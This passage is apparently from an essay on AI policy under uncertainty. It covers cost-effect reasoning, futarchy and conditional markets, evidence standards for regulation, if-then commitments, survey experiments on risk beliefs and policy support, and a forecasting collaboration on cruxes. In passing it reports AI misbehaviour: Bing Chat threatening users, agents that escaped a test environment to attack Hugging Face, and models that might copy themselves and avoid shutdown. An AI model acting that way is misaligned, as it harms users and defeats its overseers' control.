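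| Source of risk | No further measures | Pragmatic measures | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 10 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 points |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | About 10 points |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 7 points |

These effects can't be added together, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both of the first two rows.

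Even a single row is hard to use. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the measures short on purpose, and they accept that the experts may have had different policies in mind. By contrast, the biosecurity experts who estimated the effect of two safeguards at 0.85 points knew which safeguards they were judging. Saeri and colleagues also stipulated that the efforts would be cost-effective, so their experts' answers can't show whether any particular policy is worth its cost.

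The size of the loss is unclear too. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths over a hundred times as costly as $100 billion in damage. A 9-point effect could justify very expensive controls if the harm were a million deaths, but only modest ones if it were $100 billion in damage.

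Saeri and colleagues argue that much more action is needed on the remaining risks, since many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Using such a limit is a different way to decide, with the advantage that nobody has to put a value on the loss. But a 12% risk that remains after pragmatic measures is a reason to adopt further measures only if one of them would reduce it at an acceptable cost.

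### Betting on policies

Governments could also let people bet on what a policy would do. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government that would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Speculators would bet on how high it would be if a proposed policy became law and, separately, if it didn't. The exchange would cancel bets whose condition was not met and return the money. If the prices clearly showed that the policy would raise expected welfare, it would become law.

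This matches the division between facts and values in the cost-effect rule, since voters would decide what counts as a loss and traders would estimate what the policy does. Such a market would work badly for human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen. A market on AI controls would therefore have to use smaller disasters or another indicator of danger.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, introduced paired forecasts of this kind in *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B’) With New Conditional Pairs*, as a step towards understanding the impact of events and policies. In one example, forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be below $1 trillion by 2025 if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Bing's success may not account for all of that 12-point difference, because a new technology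 that drew people away from Google might have both helped Bing and hurt Alphabet.

A blogger called Anders_H constructed a case in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) where the prices differ although the choice has no effect at all. Americans are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush for president and fear a nuclear attack by North Korea. There are seven equally likely possibilities:

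- In four, Kim Jong Un stays in power. Clinton wins two of these and Bush wins two, and North Korea attacks once under each of them.
- In the other three, rebels overthrow Kim and there is no attack. Clinton wins one of these and Bush wins two.

Anders_H assumes that changing who wins the election would never change whether an attack happens. An attack happens in two of the seven possibilities, so the risk is 29% whichever candidate the voters choose. But an attack happens in one of the three possibilities where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so market prices would imply a risk of 33% if Clinton wins and 25% if Bush wins. Voters who relied on these prices would choose Bush to reduce the risk of an attack, even though electing him would not reduce it.

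The same thing can happen with AI laws. In the earlier example, Congress was more likely to pass a licensing law if AI was hard to control. So traders would put the risk at about 18% with the law and 7% without it, even though the law reduces the risk.

Letting the prices decide the policy doesn't necessarily help, as the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, with 59% probability, or always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a coin lands heads. The organiser will flip only the coin with the higher price and refund everyone who bet on the other.

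Suppose everyone will find out before trading ends whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails, and you can buy a contract on it today for 90 cents. If it always lands heads, its price will stay high and you will make 10 cents. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip coin A and you will get your 90 cents back. You can't lose, so the contract is worth far more than 59 cents to you, even though coin A is more likely to land heads. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders bid the price of coin B far above that of coin A.

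In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that such prices are misleading, but said the problem arises only if new information comes out after traders set prices and before someone makes the decision. He proposed letting people with inside information trade, announcing the moment of decision shortly beforehand, and using the prices from just before the decision. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market could offer "wait" as another option at each possible moment.

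This would solve the problem in the licensing example if traders knew as much as Congress by the time of the vote. Once everyone knew that AI was hard to control, the prices would be 30% without the law and 20% with it, and the difference would be the law's true effect. It would not solve the problem if senators voted after a secret briefing.

Another solution is to make some decisions at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always choosing the option with the best price doesn't reliably reward honest forecasts, whereas giving every option some chance of selection can. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, to get sound estimates of what happens without them.

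One reader asked whether the bets would then have to be specifically about random rejections. They probably would. If a proposal has an even chance of passing on its merits, it fails on its merits 50% of the time and by lottery 2.5% of the time, so fewer than one failure in twenty is random. Few legislatures would decide a treaty on AI by lottery anyway. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but thinks people should read them as cautiously as they would any correlation.

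### Separating the assessment from the decision

Long before AI, governments faced the question of who should estimate a risk and who should choose the response. In the early 1980s, critics accused US agencies of letting the regulations they wanted, or wanted to avoid, influence their estimates of how dangerous chemicals were. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how serious a harm is, from risk management, which chooses a response. The council told agencies to keep the two distinct, but rejected moving assessment to a separate organisation.

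By 2009, some assessments had gone on for more than a decade, and the results often didn't help officials choose between policies. The council's *Science and Decisions* recommended that officials and assessors list the options at the start so that the assessment could compare them. The council still wanted to stop officials from influencing the results.

In Miriam's case, an assessor who had not considered the options might give her only the overall estimate of 8.4%, which she can't use in the cost-effect rule. An assessor who knew she was considering controls could give her 12% and 3%. But knowing the options also makes solution aversion possible, so assessors should decide how they will judge the evidence before they learn which policies are under discussion.

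The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, summarises research on AI's capabilities, its risks and ways to reduce them. It avoids policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to use the same summary. Its evidence on how well safeguards work can still help governments estimate a policy's effect, while leaving them to decide whether that effect justifies the policy's drawbacks.

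### Values in the estimate itself

Some philosophers doubt that assessors can leave values to someone else. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide when the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough to accept it, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

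How sure someone needs to be before acting depends on how bad each mistake would be. If ignoring a real danger would be nine times as bad as acting on a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the danger is more than 10% likely. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so no single standard of acceptance would suit everyone. On this view Miriam can report 12% and 3%, and people who disagree about the loss can use the same numbers.

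Rudner had anticipated this reply, and said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey could answer that scientists can state a degree of confidence without also deciding to accept that they have it. Heather Douglas's stronger objection, made in 2000, is that scientists make choices that involve values before they have any probability to report. In a study of rats exposed to dioxin, for example, pathologists disagreed about which slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely but a missed danger less likely.

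Tests of AI involve similar choices. For example, someone has to decide whether a model that benefited from the faulty router in AISI's Zero Energy test has solved the range.

Assessors can often report the result both ways. Miriam's policy effect came to 10.4 points when she allowed for the router and 12.3 when she didn't. If the controls cost 6% of the loss, she should support them either way. In other cases such a choice will change the decision, and no assessor can report every combination of dozens of small choices.

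Douglas also insists that values can't take the place of evidence, though they can help decide how much evidence is enough. Someone who thinks extinction would be unimaginably bad has a good reason to act on a 1% risk, but not to call it 10%. Likewise, the drawbacks of regulation are no reason to lower the estimate of the risk.

### How much evidence to demand before regulating

The same question has divided researchers who write about AI policy. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, argued that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. It called for research on the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do without it, and for a plan matching possible policies to different conditions.

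Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard would leave some dangers neglected, because the available evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and unprecedented disasters don't appear in past records. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

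Casper and colleagues also pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more evidence to delay regulation, and that the article didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI or other technology companies. Both are reasons to read the call for evidence carefully, but neither shows it is wrong. People with no financial interest can also want strong evidence before accepting an expensive law.

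Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, much as food rules may ban an ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work and often require them to document it, much as food companies have to print nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

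The two groups disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want a high standard only for highly committal policies, and they too called for incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group didn't say how regulators should bring these about. Bommasani also co-wrote the survey by Uuk and colleagues, in which experts gave some of their highest ratings to incident reporting, independent audits and whistleblower protections. The two groups still disagree mainly about whether governments should make such measures compulsory now.

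The cost-effect rule supports much of what both groups say. A policy that costs 6% of the loss needs a policy effect above 6 points, while one that costs a thousandth as much needs an effect above only 0.006 points. Process rules can also make waiting more useful. In the inspector example, Miriam gains from waiting only if someone runs the trial, and a law requiring companies to let inspectors examine their models could make the trial possible.

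But process rules aren't always cheap. Casper and colleagues are probably right that registering a model takes little more than paperwork. Compulsory outside audits could cost much more, particularly for a small company, and requiring a developer to pass an audit before releasing a model is close to a substantive rule.

The rule also has no separate requirement for strong evidence. Weak evidence matters because it justifies only a small revision of the estimate, or makes it worthwhile to wait and learn more. Someone who lowers their estimate of a policy's effect because the evidence is weak, and then rejects the policy for the same reason, has counted the weakness twice. A high standard of evidence can still be a sensible safeguard if the people making the estimates tend to exaggerate, but governments should then be equally strict about claims that a policy would be ruinously expensive.

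### Agreeing on the response in advance

Governments and companies can also promise how they will respond to a piece of evidence before they have it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, called such promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. For example, a company might promise not to release a model without strong safeguards if the model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Miriam did something similar when she recorded how a test result would change her estimate, but an if-then commitment fixes an action instead of a belief.

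These commitments can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Helen thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI model will pass some alarming test, and Owen thinks the chance is 60%. They agree that controls costing 6% of the loss would cut the risk by 12 percentage points if a model passes and would achieve nothing if none does.

Helen expects adopting the controls today to have a benefit of 0.6 points, and Owen expects 7.2. After subtracting the cost, she expects a net loss and opposes them, while he expects a net gain of 1.2 points and supports them. Both can support a promise to adopt the controls only if a model passes, because she expects a net gain of 0.3 points from it and he expects 3.6. Owen therefore prefers the promise to immediate controls.

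This assumes that the test gives a warning in time. If the warning came too late two thirds of the time, Owen's gain from the promise would fall to 1.2 points, and he would do just as well by adopting the controls now. A model might also go undetected if the test was badly designed or nobody ran it.

People can also dispute whether the condition has been met. After o3 matched the virologists, forecasters could claim that the test was easier than it had seemed. A company could do the same, and it has a stronger motive than the forecasters if it would otherwise have to halt a profitable product. Such a claim is harder to make when an outside body sets the threshold, as in the survey by Uuk and colleagues.

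A company can also withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A law is harder to repeal and also binds competitors. But the response has to be ready when the evidence arrives. A commitment to send in inspectors once a model passes a test is of little use if training the inspectors takes three years, so a government may have to pay for part of the response before knowing whether it will be needed.

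## Whether policy views follow when beliefs about risk change

By the cost-effect rule, someone who revises their estimate of AI risk should change their mind about a policy only if the revision moves the policy's effect past its cost. Miriam puts the cost of the controls at 6% of the loss from a catastrophe, so she supports them both when their effect is 9 points and when news about AI's capabilities raises that effect to 12.3 points. Someone who puts the cost at 15% should oppose them in both cases. Only people who put it between 9% and 12.3% should change their minds.

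Even perfect reasoners might therefore change their policy views only a little. Suppose everyone raises their estimate of the risk without a licensing law from 50% to 57%, and thinks the law would remove a tenth of the risk. The reduction they expect from the law rises from 5 percentage points to 5.7. If people's estimates of the law's cost are spread evenly between zero and 20% of the loss that a catastrophe would cause, support rises from 25% to 28.5%. An experiment comparing two random groups would need about 2,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. But if most people put the cost between 5% and 6%, far more of them would come to support the law after the same revision.

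So the strength of the link between people's beliefs about risk and their policy views doesn't by itself show whether they have made a mistake. Miriam, for instance, had good reason to oppose the controls when she learned that inspectors did their job poorly, even though her overall estimate of the risk had risen.

### Who wants more regulation

People who expect AI to do harm are more likely to want it regulated, but many who expect it to do good want that too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. Among those who expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it. The share was 57% among those who expected equal good and bad, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact.

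Only 7% of the sample, or about 93 people, were in the most optimistic group, so the 43% could easily be wrong by 10 points either way. Their answer still makes sense, because a person can expect AI to cure diseases and also think that a cheap law would make it safer. Not all of the most pessimistic people wanted more regulation, and some of them may think it wouldn't work.

The difference between the parties was smaller than the difference between optimists and pessimists, but it wasn't small. 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans answered "too little". The researchers stress that AI regulation divides Americans less than other issues do, based partly on a question about whether Kamala Harris would have handled each issue better than Donald Trump. Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to say she would have done better on AI regulation, compared with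 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. But 65 points is still a very large gap, and the question mostly measures what people think of the two politicians. Some Democrats may also have answered "too little" because they distrust the present administration, as Pew's figures on confidence in government suggest.

The survey can't show whether the pessimism or the wish for regulation came first. It also covered AI's impact in general, which includes jobs and electricity bills as well as catastrophe.

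For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues asked 3,524 American adults in spring 2021 whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government. People who saw more benefit were much more likely to support using AI, but perceived benefit was much less strongly related to whether they wanted it managed or regulated.

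The researchers also surveyed 425 students who were finishing a graduate course in AI, most of whom worked in computing. On five-point scales, the students' average rating was 0.82 points higher than the public's for AI's benefit to society and 1.17 points higher for support for its use. Their support for government regulation differed from the public's by only 0.02 points.

General attitudes to society and technology seem to matter more. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and distrust of technology. Their statistical model explained 20% of the variation in support for regulation, and 8% when they removed the direct influence of these four attitudes. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit in AI and were less keen on its use, but they were also less keen on government regulation. If their views of regulation rested mainly on their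 views of AI, we would expect them to be more keen on regulation.

This study is only indirect evidence about risk, because someone can think AI is both very useful and very dangerous. The model also assumed that perceived benefit affects support and not the reverse, and the survey took place before ChatGPT existed.

### Arguments about catastrophe

Testing whether policy views follow beliefs requires changing the beliefs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried this with 111 AI experts, mostly academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold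 Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

After the reading, the experts were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the study could have detected only a large effect. Field suggests that people may have been defensive. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read may also contain little that is new to an AI expert. It would help to know whether the passages had more effect on people who hadn't met the arguments before. Many hadn't, since 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.

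Experts' technical beliefs were correlated with their views on when to build AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. People who wanted AGI soon gave an average score of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, while those who never wanted it built gave 1.8. But this compares different people at one time. Field reports answers from before and after the reading for the nine statements but not for the question about timing, so the experiment can't show whether changing people's beliefs would have changed when they wanted AGI built.

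The experts' answers also show that a person can think a risk is exaggerated without thinking it should be ignored. Although 43% said that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The audience at the Harvard lecture in March 2026 changed their estimates more. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI threatens human survival, and Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares matched the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. The respondents' average estimate of the risk, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher band, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same one.

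| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers should revise their estimates most if the arguments are good, because they are hearing them for the first time, but they might also do so if the arguments are bad, because they know fewer objections. The experts' average fell because two of the ten lowered their estimates, and two people are too few to show a trend.

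Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people out of 89, but only six had not already agreed. Overall agreement understates the change in priorities, because the share who *strongly* agreed rose from 73% to 85%, a net gain of 11 people.

The results call for caution because the audience chose to attend, and only about half of the 180 people there are in the matched sample. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted, although the poll was anonymous. There was no comparison group. Most importantly for policy, a person who calls extinction risk a global priority might want a treaty, a licensing law or just more money for research. The organisers would have had to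 ask about a law to learn whether support for it follows, preferably with a less convinced audience. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

People may also support regulation for reasons unrelated to extinction. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study in which Fabrizio Gilardi, Emma Hoes and colleagues at the University of Zurich showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs. Overall, people were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

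These findings are about worry, not support for any policy, but they suggest why support might not rise after a warning about extinction. Someone who already wants AI companies regulated because of biased hiring software can come to fear extinction too and still give the same answer about regulation.

### Experiments that also measured policy support

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* points out that researchers know surprisingly little about how people's views of AI's risks affect the regulation they want. Most of the relevant experiments are about jobs, and their results differ.

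The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the predicted timing of job losses from AI affects support for policy responses. They divided 2,440 American adults into a control group and three groups that read forecasts of job losses from "transformative AI" by 2026, 2030 or 2060 (UC Merced, 2025). The survey took place in March 2024 (ScienceBlog). Support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income hardly changed.

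The forecasts hardly changed people's beliefs either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that participants expected automation only a little sooner, if at all, so we can't learn much from this experiment about whether policy views follow beliefs. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment would also probably have missed a change of less than 5 percentage points in a yes-or-no answer.

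Zhang's earlier work is better evidence of a weak link. In her three experiments, reported in the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), making people more aware of workplace automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. By contrast, Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) describes an experiment in which fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union, but not to learn new skills or change occupation.

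An average can hide changes in both directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about how automation is likely to affect jobs. The information made people less concerned, but it had opposite effects on the policies they wanted, depending on what they already believed about the future of work.

Whether policy views change also depends on the type of policy. In a 2025 experiment, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the most common core task in each worker's occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that this affected workers' support for restrictions, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not their support for traditional redistribution.

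In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) measured both beliefs and policy views on scales from −100 to 100. They first gave each of 2,142 Americans a message about AI's environmental benefits, a message about its environmental harms, or no message.

| Change compared with no message | Message about benefits | Message about costs |
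|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | +21 | −29 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4 | +5 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15 | −6 |

Support for regulation moved in the expected direction, but after the message about costs it moved less than a fifth as much as belief did. Both changes in support for regulation are close to what chance could produce. After the message about benefits, support for the subsidy moved about three quarters as much as belief did, probably because that message described how AI saves energy in buildings, which is what the subsidy would pay for. The message therefore also gave people information about whether the subsidy would work. The message about costs described AI's high electricity use, but did not address whether regulation would reduce it. Similarly, a warning that AI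 is dangerous leaves people to judge for themselves how much a licensing law would help.

In the largest of these experiments, Battiston and colleagues gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either an invented political statement about automation and AI or no statement. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%. An optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points, and a balanced one raised it by 4.

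Changes in belief may not be the only cause of those results, because each statement also promised policies. The pessimistic one said that jobs would disappear and that the government would protect workers, so it may have increased support for that protection without changing what people thought about AI. All three statements, including the optimistic one, also slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and spending on education, perhaps because simply reading a politician's statement on the subject made people more inclined to favour doing something.

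People's stated intentions were also a poor guide to their actions. Almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one.

### Corrected facts outside AI

On other subjects too, researchers have found that people's policy views can stay the same when their factual beliefs change. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In 2019, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported seven survey experiments in which they gave people the correct figures. People's estimates became more accurate, but their attitudes to immigration barely changed.

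Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found something similar when they showed people fact-checks of claims that Donald Trump made during the 2016 presidential campaign. Even his supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him didn't measurably change.

Neither result shows that people were unreasonable. A voter who likes Trump's positions on taxes and judges can reasonably still support him after learning that he was wrong about crime. Someone may oppose immigration because they think it lowers wages or because they object to people breaking the law, and neither reason depends much on whether immigrants make up 14% of the population or 30%.

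Hopkins and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people overestimate the number of immigrants because they already dislike immigration. Correcting a belief that results from an attitude probably wouldn't change the attitude. Similarly, in a case of solution aversion, a good argument might convince someone that AI is dangerous without reducing their dislike of regulation.

There is also reason to expect a closer link for AI risk, because the probability of a catastrophe directly limits how much good a law against it can do, whereas the number of immigrants isn't in itself a benefit or a harm of immigration policy. Someone whose support for controls rests on preventing extinction should care a great deal whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

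### Explaining a weak link

At least four explanations are possible when a group's beliefs about risk change but its policy views don't, and each would produce a different pattern in the data.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | People accept the new risk, then change their view of how well the policy works or what it costs, with no new evidence about either |
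| The policy view rests on other grounds | Support stays the same when people imagine a far larger or smaller risk, but changes when they learn about something else, such as cost or present harms |
| The belief changed too little | Support changes about as much as people's own estimates imply, and stronger evidence changes it more |
| The measure could not move | Most people began at the top or bottom of the scale, and a finer scale shows a change |

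The Harvard figures on global priority clearly had little room to change. Menon and Zhang's experiment probably changed beliefs too little to affect policy views. The students surveyed by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues saw much more benefit in AI than the public did, but were no more or less keen on government regulation. They may have had other grounds for their views on regulation. None of these studies tested for motivated reasoning about policy, because none asked people how well a policy would work both before and after changing their beliefs about the risk.

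The attack on Hugging Face led Daniel to more than double his estimate of the risk. He had thought the licensing law would remove a twentieth of the risk, so his estimate of the law's effect should rise from 0.5 percentage points to 1.1. If he now decided that the law would remove only a fortieth, the effect would stay at about 0.5 points and he could keep opposing the law without reconsidering. He might have a good reason to lower the fraction, but the report on the attack contained no evidence about licensing.

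A supporter can do the same thing in reverse. Owen put the risk at 20% and thought the law would remove 15% of it, or 3 percentage points. If reassuring evidence about AI halves his estimate of the risk, his estimate of the law's effect should fall to 1.5 points. But if he then decides that the law would remove 30% of the risk, he is back at 3 points.

An experiment could check for this by asking everyone four things before and after they read some evidence about AI:

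- how likely a catastrophe is without the law
- how likely it is with the law
- how many points of risk the law would have to remove to be worth its cost
- how strongly they support the law, from 0 to 100

A random half of the participants should read alarming evidence and the other half reassuring evidence, so that the researchers can check whether supporters as well as opponents protect their views. The evidence should be about the danger, not the law. A third group that read nothing about AI would show how much people's answers change just because they are asked twice.

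The answers would give a prediction for each person. Suppose 1,000 people read the alarming evidence, and it takes the law's effect past the level that ten opponents said they required. If all ten switched sides, support would rise by only one percentage point, but the link between beliefs about risk and policy views would be as strong as it should be. If the effect passed that level for 200 opponents and only ten switched, there could be different explanations for the other 190. Some might have raised the level they required after reading the evidence, which would point to motivated reasoning. Others might have kept the same level and still opposed the law, in which case the number they gave was probably never their reason for opposing it.

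To find people's real reason for opposing the law, researchers could ask whether they would still oppose it if the risk were ten times as high, or if licences cost companies nothing. People aren't always right about what would change their minds, so it would be better to randomly assign them to see evidence about either the law's cost or how well inspectors do their job, and compare how much each changes their support.

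The researchers should also survey everyone again a month later. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience straight after the event, and Field acknowledged that he hadn't tested whether changes of opinion last. People may need time to work out what a new belief means for policy, so support could rise later, or the belief could fade before it affects their policy views.

A survey experiment that ran from 16 to 27 June 2026 has some of these features. According to its registration, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), participants watched one of three randomly chosen videos, and the researchers planned to measure their expectations about jobs and incomes and their support for regulating AI. That would let them compare how far each moved. But the main outcomes don't include beliefs about the chance of a catastrophe or about how well regulation would work. Without a measure of beliefs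 about how well regulation would work, it would be hard to tell motivated reasoning from a view that rests on other grounds.

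## Finding out what a disagreement about AI risk is about

Two people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 20% may disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, how well governments will respond, or what counts as a catastrophe. They could argue about the two numbers for hours without finding out which. Researchers have tried to find the source of such disagreements by bringing opponents together for weeks of discussion, and by comparing the arguments people make in public. Two people can also try structured conversations on their own.

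### Eight weeks of discussion

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. (A version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.) The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had each put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in its 2022 tournament. It also recruited 11 people concerned about AI, whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

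The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning that humanity would die out or suffer a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued on an online forum, and each had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two changes are similar in terms of odds, though the second is far larger in percentage points. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of danger would produce the sceptics' change, and evidence with a ratio of 1.3 in favour of safety would produce the concerned group's.

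Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but not all of this change came from persuasion. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI, or might respond. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to take the subject seriously. A better policy response is a good reason to lower an overall estimate of risk, but not an estimate that assumes no further controls.

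On some other questions the groups were much closer.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of six bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| At least one of the six in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
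| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The six bad outcomes were three routes to extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and two ways for AI to make people's lives much worse.

The groups therefore agreed that the technology was coming, and they nearly agreed that it might eventually go badly. They disagreed about how soon, and about whether anyone would survive. Although their totals were similar, they also feared different outcomes. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI in a way that made life much worse.

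### The best crux they could find

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the disputed issue. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all due to be answered by 2030.

The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

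| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Averaging their two forecasts as odds gives about a 22% chance of a yes. Weighting the last two gaps accordingly gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, so learning the answer should bring Blake and Yael about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%.

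If the answer is yes, Blake and Yael would both worry more, but the gap between them would widen because Yael's view would change much more. The gap is still expected to narrow on average because the likelier answer is no, which would reassure Yael and leave Blake's view almost unchanged. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped their test environment, but the attack doesn't settle the question because a yes requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

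If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics expected to revise very little because they thought METR had only a 1% chance of finding them, so the 5% doesn't show that they were closed-minded.

The 5% is also the effect of a single question. The institute didn't ask how people would revise their beliefs if several cruxes had the same answer, and three or four alarming results together might change those beliefs far more than any one of them.

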